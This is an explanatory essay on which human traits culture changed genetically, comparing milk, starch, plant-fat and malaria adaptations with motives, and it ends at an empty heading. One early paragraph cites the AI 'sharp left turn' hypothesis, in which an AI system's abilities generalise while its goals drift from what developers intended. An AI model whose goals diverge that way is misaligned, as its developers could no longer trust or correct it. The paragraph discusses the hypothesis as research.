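# Which human traits culture changed genetically: diet, immunity and skin colour compared with cognition and motivation

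## The question, and the genetics needed to follow it

In gene–culture coevolution, cultural practices alter natural selection on genes, and genes in turn affect culture. The textbook example in humans is milk digestion. Most people lose the ability to digest milk as they grow up, but many adults keep it in populations with a long history of dairying, where a genetic variant that preserves it became common. Researchers have proposed similar histories for variants that affect starch digestion, malaria resistance and lightness of skin. No equally accepted case exists for a drive, such as sexual desire or concern for status, or for a value, such as a belief about how many children a couple should have.

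The candidates that followed the milk case also tend to involve diet. In *Not by selection alone*, a review of the field, Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) list proposed adaptations to fats, starch, alcohol and minerals such as iron and zinc. They also note that theorists use gene–culture coevolution to explain large-scale cooperation and musicality, but those theories describe how a trait of the whole species could have arisen and do not start from an identified piece of DNA. Culture may have changed human bodies genetically but not human motives, or geneticists may find it easier to trace an enzyme than a desire. Both explanations could be partly true.

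The answer matters to an argument about artificial intelligence. According to the "sharp left turn" hypothesis, an AI system's abilities may suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment (the match between its goals and what its developers intended) does not. Proponents often illustrate this with human evolution. They argue that human abilities grew faster than natural selection could act, that human motives no longer led reliably to reproductive success, and that no genetic correction followed. This last claim has some support if culture altered the genes behind digestion and immunity within a few thousand years while the genes behind motives stayed as they were, but less if the genes behind motives changed too and nobody has had the means to notice.

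### How a practice changes a gene

Researchers in this field define culture as whatever people learn from one another by imitation, teaching or other social means, including skills, tools, beliefs and rules. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, treat it as a second system of inheritance that operates alongside the genetic one and usually changes faster. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a stretch of DNA. Each person carries two copies of most stretches, one from each parent, and an allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that stretch in a population.

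The loop begins with a practice that many people share and pass on, such as keeping cows and drinking their milk. The practice changes who survives or how many children they raise. For example, an adult who digests milk well may survive a bad year that kills a neighbour. If the people who benefit differ genetically from those who do not, their alleles become more common in the next generation. After enough generations, the trait becomes common too. The loop closes when the trait affects the practice, such as when a population of milk drinkers gains more from each cow and so has more reason to keep a herd.

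Any of these links can fail. The practice may die out before allele frequencies change much. People may not differ genetically in the relevant trait. Or the practice may have no effect on births and deaths. If a festival lasts a thousand years but doesn't change how many children people raise, it exerts no selection.

Culture can also weaken selection. People who entered cold regions with clothing, shelter and fire did not first have to evolve genetic adaptations to the cold. Richerson and colleagues add that clothing and fire also exposed people to new selection, by letting them live in places where selection favoured lighter skin and a stockier build. Waring and Wood, whose theory is described in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, go further and argue that culture now adapts so quickly that it routinely solves problems before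 genetic adaptation can, as when eyeglasses or surgery correct poor sight. Culture could weaken selection on temperament too. A marriage custom that found spouses for timid and bold people alike would remove one of the differences in reproduction on which selection could act.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

Researchers define gene–culture coevolution differently. Ecologists who study relationships like that between a flower and its pollinator speak of coevolution only where each changes the other. Most work on humans uses a looser definition, counting any case in which a cultural practice alters natural selection on genes. Kasser and colleagues call this the narrow sense because selection is the only process it includes. They propose a broad sense that also includes migration, which carries alleles from one population to another, and genetic drift, in which allele frequencies change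 because some people happen by chance to leave more children than others.

One of the review's examples is the kula, a ring of gift exchange among islands off the eastern tip of New Guinea, in which mostly men made the voyages and traded shell necklaces and armbands. In 2014, van Oven and colleagues compared DNA that passes only from father to son with DNA that passes only through mothers. Across the kula islands, the fathers' DNA was much more uniform than the mothers', as expected if the voyagers left children along the route. This could happen without any of the alleles involved being useful. The direction of cause is less certain. Later genome-wide data place the links between the islands thousands of years ago, well before the archaeological evidence of the kula, so the exchange may have followed old ties of kinship as much as it created new ones.

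Whether culture changed human motives genetically is mostly a question in the narrow sense, because it asks whether selection reshaped a trait. The broad sense matters because it includes rival explanations, such as migration and drift. According to Kasser and colleagues, Simon and Coop (2024) compared Europeans of about 5,000 years ago with living Europeans and attributed virtually all the change in allele frequencies to migration and drift. The milk variant was spreading through the same region over the same period, under some of the strongest selection in the human genome, but it barely affected the overall pattern. A change in frequency alone is therefore weak evidence of selection.

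### How fast an allele spreads

Suppose that each copy of an allele leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation for every one that the alternative version leaves. The number *s* is the selection coefficient. If the allele has frequency *p* now, its frequency in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{(1+s)\,p}{1+sp}$$

and, as long as *s* is small, the change in one generation is roughly

$$\Delta p \approx s\,p\,(1-p).$$

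The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes an allele spread slowly when it is rare and again when it is very common. With *s* = 2%, an allele at a frequency of 1% gains about 0.02 percentage points in a generation, while an allele at 50% gains 0.5 points. When the allele is rare, few people carry it and benefit from it. Once nearly everyone has it, few copies of other alleles are left for it to replace.

The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are easier to follow because they grow by the factor 1 + *s* every generation. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they have to grow 99-fold between the two. With *s* = 2%, this takes ln 99 / ln 1.02, or about 230 generations. At 28 years per generation, that is about 6,400 years, a large part of the time since farming began. The rise from 1% to 10% takes more than half of those years.

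This calculation assumes that two copies of the allele help about twice as much as one. Often one copy gives the full benefit, and geneticists then call the allele dominant. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which estimates the strength of selection on the milk variant in South Asia, gives formulas for both cases. If everyone with at least one copy has the same 2% advantage, the formula for dominance gives about 280 generations for the rise from 1% to 50%. The rise from 50% to 99% then takes more than 5,000 generations, because most of the remaining copies of the old version are in people who also carry the new one and so have the full advantage. An advantageous allele can therefore remain well short of universal for a very long time.

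Published values of *s* also need care because papers define it differently. *Disentangling Signatures of Selection Before and After European Colonization in Latin Americans* (Mendoza-Revilla, Chacón-Duque and colleagues, 2022) uses a multiplicative model like the one described above, but in its simulations *s* is the advantage of a person with two copies of the allele. A value of 2% therefore means only about 1% per copy, and the allele takes about twice as long to spread as it would with a 2% advantage per copy.

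A 2% advantage is high compared with what geneticists have measured. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, estimated selection coefficients from the DNA of almost 16,000 ancient people. Outside one group of immune genes, the places in the genome with strong evidence of selection had a median coefficient of 0.86%, with a range of 0.43% to 4.3%. If 0.86% is the advantage per copy, an allele would take about 15,000 years to rise from a frequency of 1% to 50%, and would reach only about 18% in 10,000 years. Many alleles that began to spread with farming should therefore still be becoming more common.

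Cultural change is much faster than genetic change. Richerson and colleagues describe how the population of the New Guinea highlands exploded after sweet potatoes that tolerate cool weather arrived there a few centuries ago, and how social and economic innovations followed in one society after another. In ten or fifteen generations, an allele with a 2% advantage would have risen from a frequency of 1% to only about 1.3%. A practice, or at least its effect on survival and fertility, has to last if it is to produce a visible genetic change.

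Allele frequencies also change by chance, which is called drift. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift typically moves an allele at 1% up or down by about 0.07 percentage points in a generation, more than three times the change from a 2% advantage. A new mutation can therefore disappear by chance even if it would have been useful. But selection from a constant advantage always moves the frequency in the same direction, so its effect adds up over hundreds of generations while the random changes partly cancel, which is why long series of ancient DNA are so valuable.

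### Traits with many alleles behind them

Geneticists found the first cases of recent selection largely by looking for selective sweeps, in which a favoured allele spreads quickly through a population. Because parents pass on DNA in long blocks, the DNA near the allele spreads with it, and many people end up with the same long stretch around it. The reshuffling of DNA between generations gradually breaks up this stretch, which makes the sweep harder to detect. A sweep is easiest to see when one allele has a large effect and provides most of the advantage.

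Most human traits, including height, body fat and performance on intelligence tests, are polygenic, which means that hundreds or thousands of alleles each have a small influence on them. The standard way to find these alleles is a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. Researchers measure a trait in many people and test, at millions of points in the genome, whether people with one allele differ on average from people with another. Because so many tests would produce thousands of false results at the usual statistical threshold, they accept a link only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tries. Even then, the allele may not affect the trait. If people in one part of a country are taller because they eat better, any allele that is more common there will be linked to height. Such differences in ancestry within a sample are called population structure, and they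 can be mistaken for selection as well as for a genetic effect.

Researchers use the GWAS results to compute a polygenic score. For each allele, they multiply the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two) by the allele's estimated effect, then add up the products. The score predicts the trait imperfectly, and it predicts best for people who resemble those in the original study. Researchers can also compute it for someone who died 8,000 years ago, if the DNA survives. That score predicts how the person's alleles would have affected the trait in a modern population, and it may reveal little about how the person behaved in an ancient one.

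Selection on a polygenic trait is spread over many alleles, so the trait could change a great deal without any single allele standing out. Suppose a trait depends on 1,000 alleles of equal effect, all inherited independently and starting at a frequency of 50%. If each rises to just over 51%, the average polygenic score goes up by a full standard deviation, and someone who was average before would now rank below about five in six people. Over 10,000 years, that takes a selection coefficient of little more than 0.01% per allele. The typical margin of error in the estimates of Akbari and colleagues is 0.17%, more than ten times as large.

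Akbari and colleagues point out that brain traits depend on more places in the genome than blood and immune traits do, with smaller effects at each. Equally strong selection on both would therefore be easier to detect at individual immune genes. So the lack of a well-known allele for ambition or jealousy is weaker evidence than it seems that selection left those traits unchanged, though it is no evidence that selection changed them.

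### Four kinds of evidence

A claim that culture changed a human trait genetically needs support on four points:

1. A known variant. Geneticists can identify the allele, or for a polygenic trait the set of alleles.
2. A known effect. The variant does something to the body or mind that researchers can measure.
3. Evidence of selection. The frequency changed in a way that migration and drift do not explain.
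4. Evidence of a cultural cause. A practice created or strengthened that selection.

Many claims meet only one or two of these and assume the rest because it seems plausible. Geneticists often find evidence of selection without knowing which variant was selected, because the marker they track may only sit near that variant, which can even lie in a neighbouring gene. Richerson and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the effects of most alleles under selection in the last 10,000 years were unknown. By 2026 Akbari and colleagues could link 62% of the variants with strong evidence of selection to at least one trait in the UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic records from British volunteers. But many alleles affect several traits, and the trait that researchers measure today may not be the one that made the allele useful in the Bronze Age.

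The cultural cause is usually the hardest to establish. Akbari and colleagues report that an allele associated with straight hair and male-pattern baldness in Europeans fell from a frequency of about 50% to about 20% over the past 7,000 years, with strong evidence that selection drove the decline. But no one has established that a cultural practice caused this selection. One can guess at causes, such as wearing hats or a change in what people found attractive, but no evidence so far shows which guesses are better.

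A geographic match between a practice and an allele also doesn't show that the practice caused selection for the allele. Children tend to get their language from their parents along with their genes, so when a population splits and its branches move apart, languages and alleles diverge together without either having influenced the other. Kasser and colleagues don't count this parallel inheritance as gene–culture coevolution, even under their broad definition. Better evidence would show that the practice came first, that selection was stronger among people who followed it than among similar people who did not, and how the practice affected survival or fertility. The milk case comes closest to this standard, though researchers are still revising their accounts of the timing, strength and mechanism of the selection.

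### Ability, drive and value

Discussions of the mind in this field often group very different things together. Kasser and colleagues, for example, write of evolved "perceptual, motivational or cognitive biases". This grouping is harmless for many purposes, but it obscures the distinction needed to compare what people can do with what they want.

An ability is something a person can do, such as remember a route, learn a language or plan a hunt. A drive is an evolved motive, such as hunger, sexual desire or concern for status. A value is something a person believes is good or right and would defend as such, such as loyalty to a clan, honesty with strangers or having a small family. When a couple decides whether to have a third child, their knowledge of contraception draws on ability, their desire for each other is a drive, and their view that two children are enough is a value. All three affect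 how many descendants they leave, and a genetic change in one need not change the others.

Lists of genetic changes driven by culture tend to lose this distinction when they cover the brain. OpenEvo's *Gene-culture Co-evolution*, a short teaching page, names five classes of genes that many biologists think spread because of the social and cultural environment. Four concern food, infection, temperature and appearance. The fifth covers brain function and development, language and the control of movement. These are all abilities, so even if every item is correct, the list contains no example of culture genetically changing a motive.

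Measured traits can also blur the distinction. Geneticists often use years of schooling because so many studies record it, but it depends on persistence, ambition, health and the parents' money as well as ability. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of schooling separately. Even the non-cognitive part doesn't identify a specific drive, because it includes everything other than cognitive skill that keeps a student in school.

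A drive also differs from the result that made it spread. Biologists measure that result as inclusive fitness, which is an individual's success in passing on copies of its genes through its own offspring and through its effect on the offspring of relatives. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries on average a quarter of an aunt's, so a woman who helps her sister raise two children who would otherwise have died adds as much to her inclusive fitness as if she had raised one more child of her own. Hardly anyone makes this calculation. People want food, sex, company and respect, and in past environments those wants tended to raise inclusive fitness. When the environment changes, the same wants can stop doing so. The growing gap between what people pursue and what would increase their inclusive fitness is called motivational drift, which is unrelated to genetic drift. The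 gap can grow without any change in the drives themselves. Genetic change would narrow it only if people whose drives still led to more surviving children passed on alleles for those drives.

Genes affect values less directly than they affect drives and abilities. Values can change within a lifetime, and a population can come to prefer small families or abandon duelling while its allele frequencies hardly change. Genes may still make some people more inclined than others to adopt a value, by influencing their temperament or how strongly they care about approval. But evidence for that would be evidence about a drive or an ability, so the four points would apply to the drive or ability rather than to the value.

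## Genetic responses to milk, starch and plant-based diets

The three best-studied genetic responses to cultural changes in diet involve the gene for lactase, an enzyme that breaks down milk sugar; the genes for amylase, which breaks down starch; and *FADS1* and *FADS2*, whose enzymes turn plant fats into longer fats that the body needs. Geneticists know roughly what the variants in each case do and can trace their spread in ancient DNA. The evidence for a cultural cause is strongest for milk and weakest for plant fats.

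### Milk

In the small intestine, the enzyme lactase splits lactose into two simpler sugars that the gut can absorb. Babies make plenty of lactase, but in most people, as in other mammals, production falls during childhood. Lactose they drink later reaches the colon undigested, where bacteria ferment it, often causing cramps, bloating and diarrhoea. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, about a third of people keep making the enzyme as adults, a trait called lactase persistence.

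The European variant is a change of one DNA letter, from C to T, in the gene *MCM6*, about 14,000 letters from the neighbouring lactase gene (*LCT*). The T keeps the body from reducing lactase production after weaning, without changing the enzyme itself. One copy is enough, as *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* explains, and in Germany and Austria 71% to 80% of people have at least one.

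Lactase persistence also evolved outside Europe, through different mutations. Geneticists have linked one other single-letter DNA change to the trait in Arab populations and three more in African ones, all within 100 letters of the European variant. Chance is unlikely to have made several mutations with the same effect common in different parts of the world, though it might explain one. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, describe strong selection for the trait in several populations in Eurasia and Africa.

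For a long time the standard explanation was a self-reinforcing loop. People who could digest milk got more food from their herds and avoided the cramps, so they raised more children. As the allele spread, communities relied more on milk, which strengthened selection for it. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, noted that the allele was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe and was unlikely to have helped anyone without a supply of fresh milk. They inferred that selection on it began in that region. If this explanation is right, milk use should have started small and grown along with the allele, and selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk.

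Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested these predictions in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. Pottery absorbs fat from food, and the carbon isotopes in the fat show whether it came from the milk of cattle, sheep or goats. They assembled 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites in Europe and southwest Asia, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Milk use was widespread from the start of farming, but its extent varied considerably across regions and over time. The main exception was Neolithic Greece, where the pots contained almost no milk fat, though people there may have kept milk in other containers. In central Europe, where selection was supposed to have begun, people used less milk throughout prehistory than people in the southeast, west or north.

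Nearly all of Europe's first dairy farmers lacked the allele. The earliest carrier among about 1,800 ancient people whose DNA was studied lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the allele became reasonably common only by about 2000 BC. This delay is compatible with the loop, because rare alleles spread slowly. The allele's overall rise fits a constant selection coefficient of 1.1% to 1.7%. At 1.4% per copy, an allele takes about 340 generations, or 9,500 years, to go from a frequency of 0.1% to 10%.

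The loop is less successful at explaining where and when the allele spread. Evershed and colleagues built a model in which the strength of selection at each place and time depended on the share of animal-fat residues that came from milk. It predicted the ancient allele frequencies no better than a model with equally strong selection everywhere. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected a link if one existed, even with moderately noisy data on milk use.

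The team also used the UK Biobank to look for a benefit in living people. Among about 333,000 white British volunteers, 92% of those without the allele used cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The allele had no meaningful association with mortality, number of children, vitamin D levels or bone density. Carriers had a slightly higher body mass index, by a hundredth of a standard deviation per copy. In China, where few adults make lactase, milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades. Most healthy people who can't digest lactose apparently drink milk without much harm.

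Evershed and colleagues therefore propose that milk was dangerous mainly to people who were already starving or sick. In their crisis mechanism, people would have drunk more fresh milk when crops failed, and diarrhoea that is unpleasant for a well-fed person can kill a malnourished one. In their chronic mechanism, farmers caught more diseases because they lived in denser settlements and close to animals, and fluid loss from undigested lactose would have made those diseases deadlier. Skeletons offer some indirect support. While the allele was spreading, deaths between the ages of 5 and 18 rose relative to deaths between 2 and 5, and the older children are the ones who would already have stopped making lactase.

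The team tested both mechanisms using more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates as a rough record of how many people lived where and when. They used swings in population as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for exposure to disease. The ancient DNA data were 689 times more probable if population swings drove selection than if selection was constant, and 284 times more probable if settlement density did.

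Those ratios are large, but one is only about 2.4 times the other, so they hardly distinguish between famine and disease as explanations. They depend on only 98 copies of the allele among about 3,000 copies of this stretch of DNA, and neither proxy measures deaths from diarrhoea. Sunlight also predicted the allele's spread better than constant selection did. This fits an older hypothesis that milk helped northern Europeans absorb calcium when weak sunlight left them short of vitamin D. But sunlight closely follows latitude, which may matter for other reasons, such as where the allele first arose or how its carriers migrated. The vitamin D hypothesis also can't explain strong selection in Africa, the Middle East and southern Asia, where milk may have been valuable as a relatively germ-free drink.

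Milk remains the best example of culture-driven genetic change. It meets the first three points of the test well, and on the fourth, dairying was almost certainly necessary, because the allele is useless to adults who never drink milk. But the amount of milk people drank no longer seems to explain why selection was strong. The effect of dairying on survival probably depended on hunger, crowding and disease, which farming and settlement also affected. A practice can therefore last for thousands of years but cause selection only in some periods.

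Cheese contains less lactose than fresh milk, and *Detection of dairy products from multiple taxa in Late Neolithic pottery* discusses the proposal that early farmers made it partly for that reason. If so, cheesemaking reduced the selection for lactose tolerance that dairying had created. Dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that researchers still need a better explanation for this. Gut bacteria may be part of the explanation, since some people who lack the known alleles can still tolerate milk.

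The genetic evidence in the European case has also become harder to interpret. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease and colleagues, 2024) estimated a selection coefficient of 1.94% for the European milk allele and found that it began to rise in frequency about 6,000 years ago. But most of the nearby variants with strong evidence of selection began to rise earlier. Selection was apparently already acting on something else in this part of the genome, and nobody yet knows what. Some of the milk allele's early rise may therefore be due to selection on a nearby variant, which would make estimates of its own advantage too high.

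### Starch

The gene *AMY1* encodes the amylase in human saliva, and *AMY2A* and *AMY2B* encode the amylase in pancreatic juice. People differ mainly in how many copies of these genes they carry. In *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024) found between 2 and 20 copies of *AMY1* per person in a worldwide sample. People with more copies tend to have more amylase in their saliva.

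Researchers suspected early on that farming had favoured extra copies of amylase genes, because populations with starchy diets had more of them. But they had trouble finding evidence of this. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals* (2016) reported no strong signal of recent selection and concluded that any selection was probably much older than farming.

The high mutation rate of these genes may explain why. Bolognini and colleagues estimate that *AMY1* gains or loses copies about 10,000 times as often as an average DNA letter changes. The same copy number has therefore arisen repeatedly, each time surrounded by different DNA. People with a favoured copy number need not share the long stretch of DNA used to detect a selective sweep, so the usual tests can miss even strong selection. When the team ran several of those tests, the results again fell short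 of the threshold.

The 2024 studies avoided this problem by reading the whole region directly. Older sequencing methods produce short fragments, which are hard to put in order when a gene repeats many times. Bolognini and colleagues used much longer fragments to reconstruct 94 copies of the region, and found 28 arrangements of the genes. They then compared ancient people's DNA with these arrangements to work out which ones those people carried.

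The first duplications are far older than farming, so farming can't have caused them. Bolognini and colleagues date the earliest one in the ancestry of living people to more than 279,000 years ago. In *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation* (2024), Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues suggest that it may have come before the split between humans and Neanderthals. Using 30 arrangements found in 98 living people, along with ancient genomes, they estimate that a common version with three copies of *AMY1* could be as much as 800,000 years old. However, the three Neanderthals and one Denisovan that Bolognini and colleagues examined all had the original number of copies, which is evidence against such an early date. In the University at Buffalo's *Why do we love carbs?* (2024), the biologist Omer Gokcumen argues that the early duplications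 supplied variation that became useful later, when people began to eat much more starch.

Frequencies did change after farming began. In Europe and the Near East, versions of the region with extra amylase genes rose from about 12% to about 86% over the past 12,000 years, and the average person gained almost three copies of *AMY1*. Migration could have produced part of this rise, because farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe and mixed with its hunter-gatherers. The researchers therefore estimated selection in three ways, with these results:

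| Method | Estimated *s* | Timing of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Constant selection and population size | 2.2% | Assumed constant for 12,000 years |
| Selection that varies over time | 2.7% on average | Strongest 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, when it approached 6%, and near zero recently |
| Simulations with migration, mixing and population growth | 1.75% | Began about 9,000 years ago |

The simulations deserve the most weight because they test the main alternative explanation. No simulation without selection produced a rise as large as the real one. The strength of selection is less certain. By the formula in the previous section, a steady rise from 12% to 86% over 12,000 years requires an advantage of only about 0.9% per copy, roughly half the lowest estimate in the table. Differences in how the models define *s* and in the start date they use for selection could account for much of this gap.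 The sample of 533 ancient genomes was also fairly small, and only 288 were good enough for the analysis of gene arrangements.

The two teams also differ somewhat on timing. The model with varying selection places most of the pressure in the first few thousand years of farming, while Yilmaz and colleagues describe a "putative adaptive increase" among European farmers over the past 4,000 years. An increase that began long after people started growing cereals would need an explanation beyond the adoption of farming, such as a change in how much starch they ate or how they cooked it.

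Comparisons between populations support the link to diet. Bolognini and colleagues compared 382 people from 33 populations and found more copies of *AMY1* in groups that traditionally farmed than in groups that hunted, fished or herded. But their test treated each person as independent, even though members of a population share ancestors, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value of 0.0019 suggests.

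Other animals are a useful check because they don't share the history of human migration. Dogs, pigs, rats and mice, which all live around people and their food, have independently gained extra amylase genes. *Independent amylase gene copy number bursts correlate with dietary preferences in mammals* reports similar increases in several separate branches of the mammal family tree, with copy numbers correlated with the amount of starch in the diet. Extra copies can also evolve without farming or contact with humans. *Convergent evolution through independent rearrangements in the primate amylase locus* (2025) describes previously unknown duplications in bonobos, orangutans and lemurs, among others.

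It is unclear how extra amylase helped people survive or have more children. Later studies did not confirm an early report that people with more copies of the amylase gene had a lower body mass index, and extra copies may be harmful, since researchers have associated them with tooth decay. The starch case has known variants, a measurable effect on an enzyme and good evidence of selection in one part of the world. Its proposed cultural cause is plausible and fits the timing, but it is less certain than the role of dairying in the milk case because no benefit has been established.

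### Fats from plants

The brain and immune system need long-chain polyunsaturated fatty acids, including the omega-3 fat DHA. Seafood contains them, but plant oils contain shorter versions that the body has to convert. The *FADS1* and *FADS2* enzymes control the slowest steps of this conversion. McGrath (2019), in *Highlight*, explains that people differ in how efficiently they convert these fats, largely because of variation in the genes for these enzymes. Geneticists distinguish an ancestral version from a more efficient derived one. *Evolution of Hominin Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Metabolism* traces the derived version back about 688,000 years, so here too farming acted on variation that already existed.

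In Europe the derived version rose from less than 10% about 10,000 years ago to between 60% and 75% today, according to *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions*. If selection alone caused a rise from 10%, each copy would have had to give an advantage of about 0.7% to 0.9%. Migration may have caused part of the rise, but Akbari and colleagues corrected for migration and found strong evidence of selection at both *FADS1* and *LCT*.

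The usual explanation is that farming changed which fats people ate. European hunter-gatherers got plenty of the longer fats from animal food, so efficient conversion would have given them little advantage, and some researchers think the ancestral version suited them better. Farmers ate more cereals and other plants, which provide mainly the shorter fats. *Interpreting Clinical Trials With Omega-3 Supplements in the Context of Ancestry* describes two studies that compared Bronze Age Europeans with living ones and attributed the pattern of selection to this change in diet. It also describes a possible parallel in South Asia, where selection favoured a different variant in *FADS2* that makes conversion more efficient. The researchers who found it proposed a more vegetarian diet as the cause.

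Farming is not the only possible cause, and selection may have favoured the derived version for different reasons at different times. The derived version is nearly universal in Africa, and *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* estimates that selection drove it to that level about 85,000 years ago, more than 70,000 years before anyone farmed. The proposed reason is that people who could make long fats from plants no longer had to live near water for fish and shellfish, and so could spread across the continent.

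A dispute about Native Americans also shows how easily a test for selection can go wrong. Nearly all Native Americans carry the ancestral version, and several studies concluded that selection had favoured it, perhaps while their ancestors lived on animal food in the Arctic. The test behind this claim compares three populations to find one that has diverged genetically from the other two. Mathieson (2020), in *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations*, argues that the populations used for comparison had changed instead. Selection favoured the derived version in Europeans, and possibly in East Asians, after their ancestors had separated from those of Native Americans. If the same version becomes common in two populations independently, the test can wrongly assign the change to the third. Ancient DNA supports Mathieson's account, because one of the supposedly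 selected versions was already common in northern Eurasia when the ancestors of Native Americans split off.

Of the three cases, plant fats therefore have the weakest evidence that diet caused the genetic change. These genes also affect cholesterol, other blood fats and several types of blood cell, so their past benefit may have had little to do with a shortage of long fats. The dietary explanation for Europe fits the timing and makes biological sense, but nobody has tested it against a detailed archaeological record the way Evershed and colleagues did for milk.

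### Why diet is easier to study than motives

Digestive genes are relatively easy to study. One gene, or a small group of neighbouring genes, accounts for much of the variation in a particular chemical reaction, and a laboratory can measure that reaction to compare people with and without a given allele. Each variant also has a large effect, so selection acts on it strongly enough that researchers can detect it in a few hundred or a few thousand ancient genomes.

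Dietary practices are also unusually easy to date. Milk leaves fat in pots, cereals leave charred grains, and the bones of herd animals show the age at slaughter, which helps archaeologists tell dairy herds from meat herds. Researchers can therefore check whether a practice came before a genetic change, and sometimes whether selection was stronger among people who followed it more intensively. A custom that rewarded patience or punished jealousy might have affected reproduction just as much, but it would leave little archaeological evidence to compare with the DNA.

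These advantages also make diet a poor guide to how much selection researchers have missed in other traits. Amylase has a known function, an obvious connection to farming and an estimated selection coefficient of around 2%, yet the standard tests did not detect recent selection on it. Geneticists detected that selection only after developing better ways to read a repetitive stretch of DNA, and they already knew which genes to examine, whereas they would not for a drive influenced by many genes.

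## Genetic responses to infectious disease and to low sunlight

Farming changed which diseases people caught as well as what they ate. Hunter-gatherers lived in small groups and moved often. In groups that small, an infection such as measles soon runs out of people to infect, because it spreads fast and leaves survivors immune. Farmers' denser settlements could keep such infections going, and their livestock carried microbes that could adapt to people. Barrie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated genetic risk for multiple sclerosis emerged in steppe pastoralist populations*, attribute a massive increase in infectious disease during the late Neolithic and Bronze Age to crowding and contact with livestock. They also note that the most recent common ancestors of many disease-causing microbes date from this period.

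Selection can act strongly on immune genes because infections kill many children before they can reproduce. A single allele can also make a large difference, for example by removing a molecule that a microbe uses to enter cells. But microbes evolve too, and new ones replace old ones, so an allele that protects people in one millennium may harm them in the next. Several alleles in the ancient DNA record rose in frequency for thousands of years and then fell.

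### Sickle cell and malaria

The sickle mutation changes one DNA letter in *HBB*, a gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Piel and Weatherall (2015), in *Sickle-cell disease*, explain that the altered haemoglobin clumps when oxygen is low and bends the cells out of shape. The misshapen cells block small blood vessels and cause anaemia, severe pain and organ damage. People with two copies of the mutation develop the disease, which often kills children under five where treatment is poor. People with one copy are usually healthy and resist severe malaria.

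In the textbook account, West African farmers cleared forest to grow yams. Rainwater then collected in sunlit pools, where malaria mosquitoes bred close to villagers they could bite. As malaria became more common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele gained a larger advantage, and the allele spread.

An allele like this can't spread to everyone. Suppose that people with no copy have a reproductive success of 1, people with one copy have 1 + *s*, and people with two copies leave no children. Here *s* is the advantage of carriers only. The allele becomes more common until the deaths of people with two copies cancel out the carriers' advantage, at a frequency of

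$$\hat{p} = \frac{s}{1+2s}.$$

*Whole-Genome-Sequence-Based Haplotypes Reveal Single Origin of the Sickle Allele* reports that the sickle allele has an average frequency of 12% in five African samples, which implies an advantage of 15.8% for people with one copy over people with none. At that frequency, about 21% of babies have one copy and 1.4% have two. In simulations that began with a single mutation, the allele disappeared by chance about three times in four. When it survived, it took about 2,400 years on average to reach 12%.

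The timing of the mutation is a problem for the textbook account. Institut Pasteur's *New research suggests earlier emergence of malaria in Africa* (2019) describes a study by Guillaume Laval, Lluis Quintana-Murci and their colleagues of 479 people from 13 populations south of the Sahara. The researchers estimated that the mutation arose around 20,000 years ago, whereas people in Central Africa adopted farming only about 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. Without malaria, a new mutation that is lethal in two copies would almost certainly have disappeared, so the researchers take the mutation's age as a minimum age for malaria in Africa.

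The haplotype study, which compared the DNA around the mutation in 156 carriers, gives a later date of about 7,300 years ago (range 3,400 to 11,100). That range includes the beginning of farming in Central Africa, but the best estimate is before farming began there. The two studies used different models of the gene's history, and nobody has fully reconciled their dates, but both imply that malaria was probably present before farmers cleared the forest.

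Farming could still have made malaria worse. If carriers had an advantage of only 5% before farming, the allele would have settled at a frequency of about 4.5%. An increase in malaria that raised the advantage to 15.8% would have brought the frequency to 12%. Farming could therefore have more than doubled the frequency of an allele that arose and first spread independently of it. The age of the mutation can't confirm or rule this out, because it doesn't show how common the allele was at any later time.

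The hunter-gatherers of the Central African rainforest provide some evidence for such an effect. According to the Institut Pasteur, they acquired the sickle mutation about 4,000 years ago by having children with farmers migrating through the forest. Malaria may have spread among them at that time because farmers were cutting down trees, but a change in climate could also have opened up the forest. The farmers certainly brought the allele, but it is less clear whether their clearing of trees caused the selection that kept it.

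Cause and effect could also run in the opposite direction, with a genetic change making a cultural one easier. MESA, which tracks malaria research, lists a project that set out to test whether the sickle allele first spread among hunter-gatherers and later helped people survive the malaria that farming made worse.

Carriers of the sickle-cell mutation in different regions have different DNA around it, which many researchers once took as evidence that it arose five separate times. Esoh and Wonkam (2021), in *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation*, conclude that it arose only once, in Africa. Sickle cell therefore lacks the repeated independent origins that make the evidence for selection on milk digestion so convincing. The evidence for selection on sickle cell is still strong, because chance alone couldn't keep such a harmful allele at 12% in so many places.

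The case also shows how slowly selection can remove an allele after its benefit ends. If malaria disappeared and people with two copies still left no children, the allele's frequency would fall from 12% to 6% in about eight generations. Reaching 1% would take another 83 generations, or more than 2,000 years, because most of the remaining copies would be in healthy carriers.

### Immune alleles in ancient DNA

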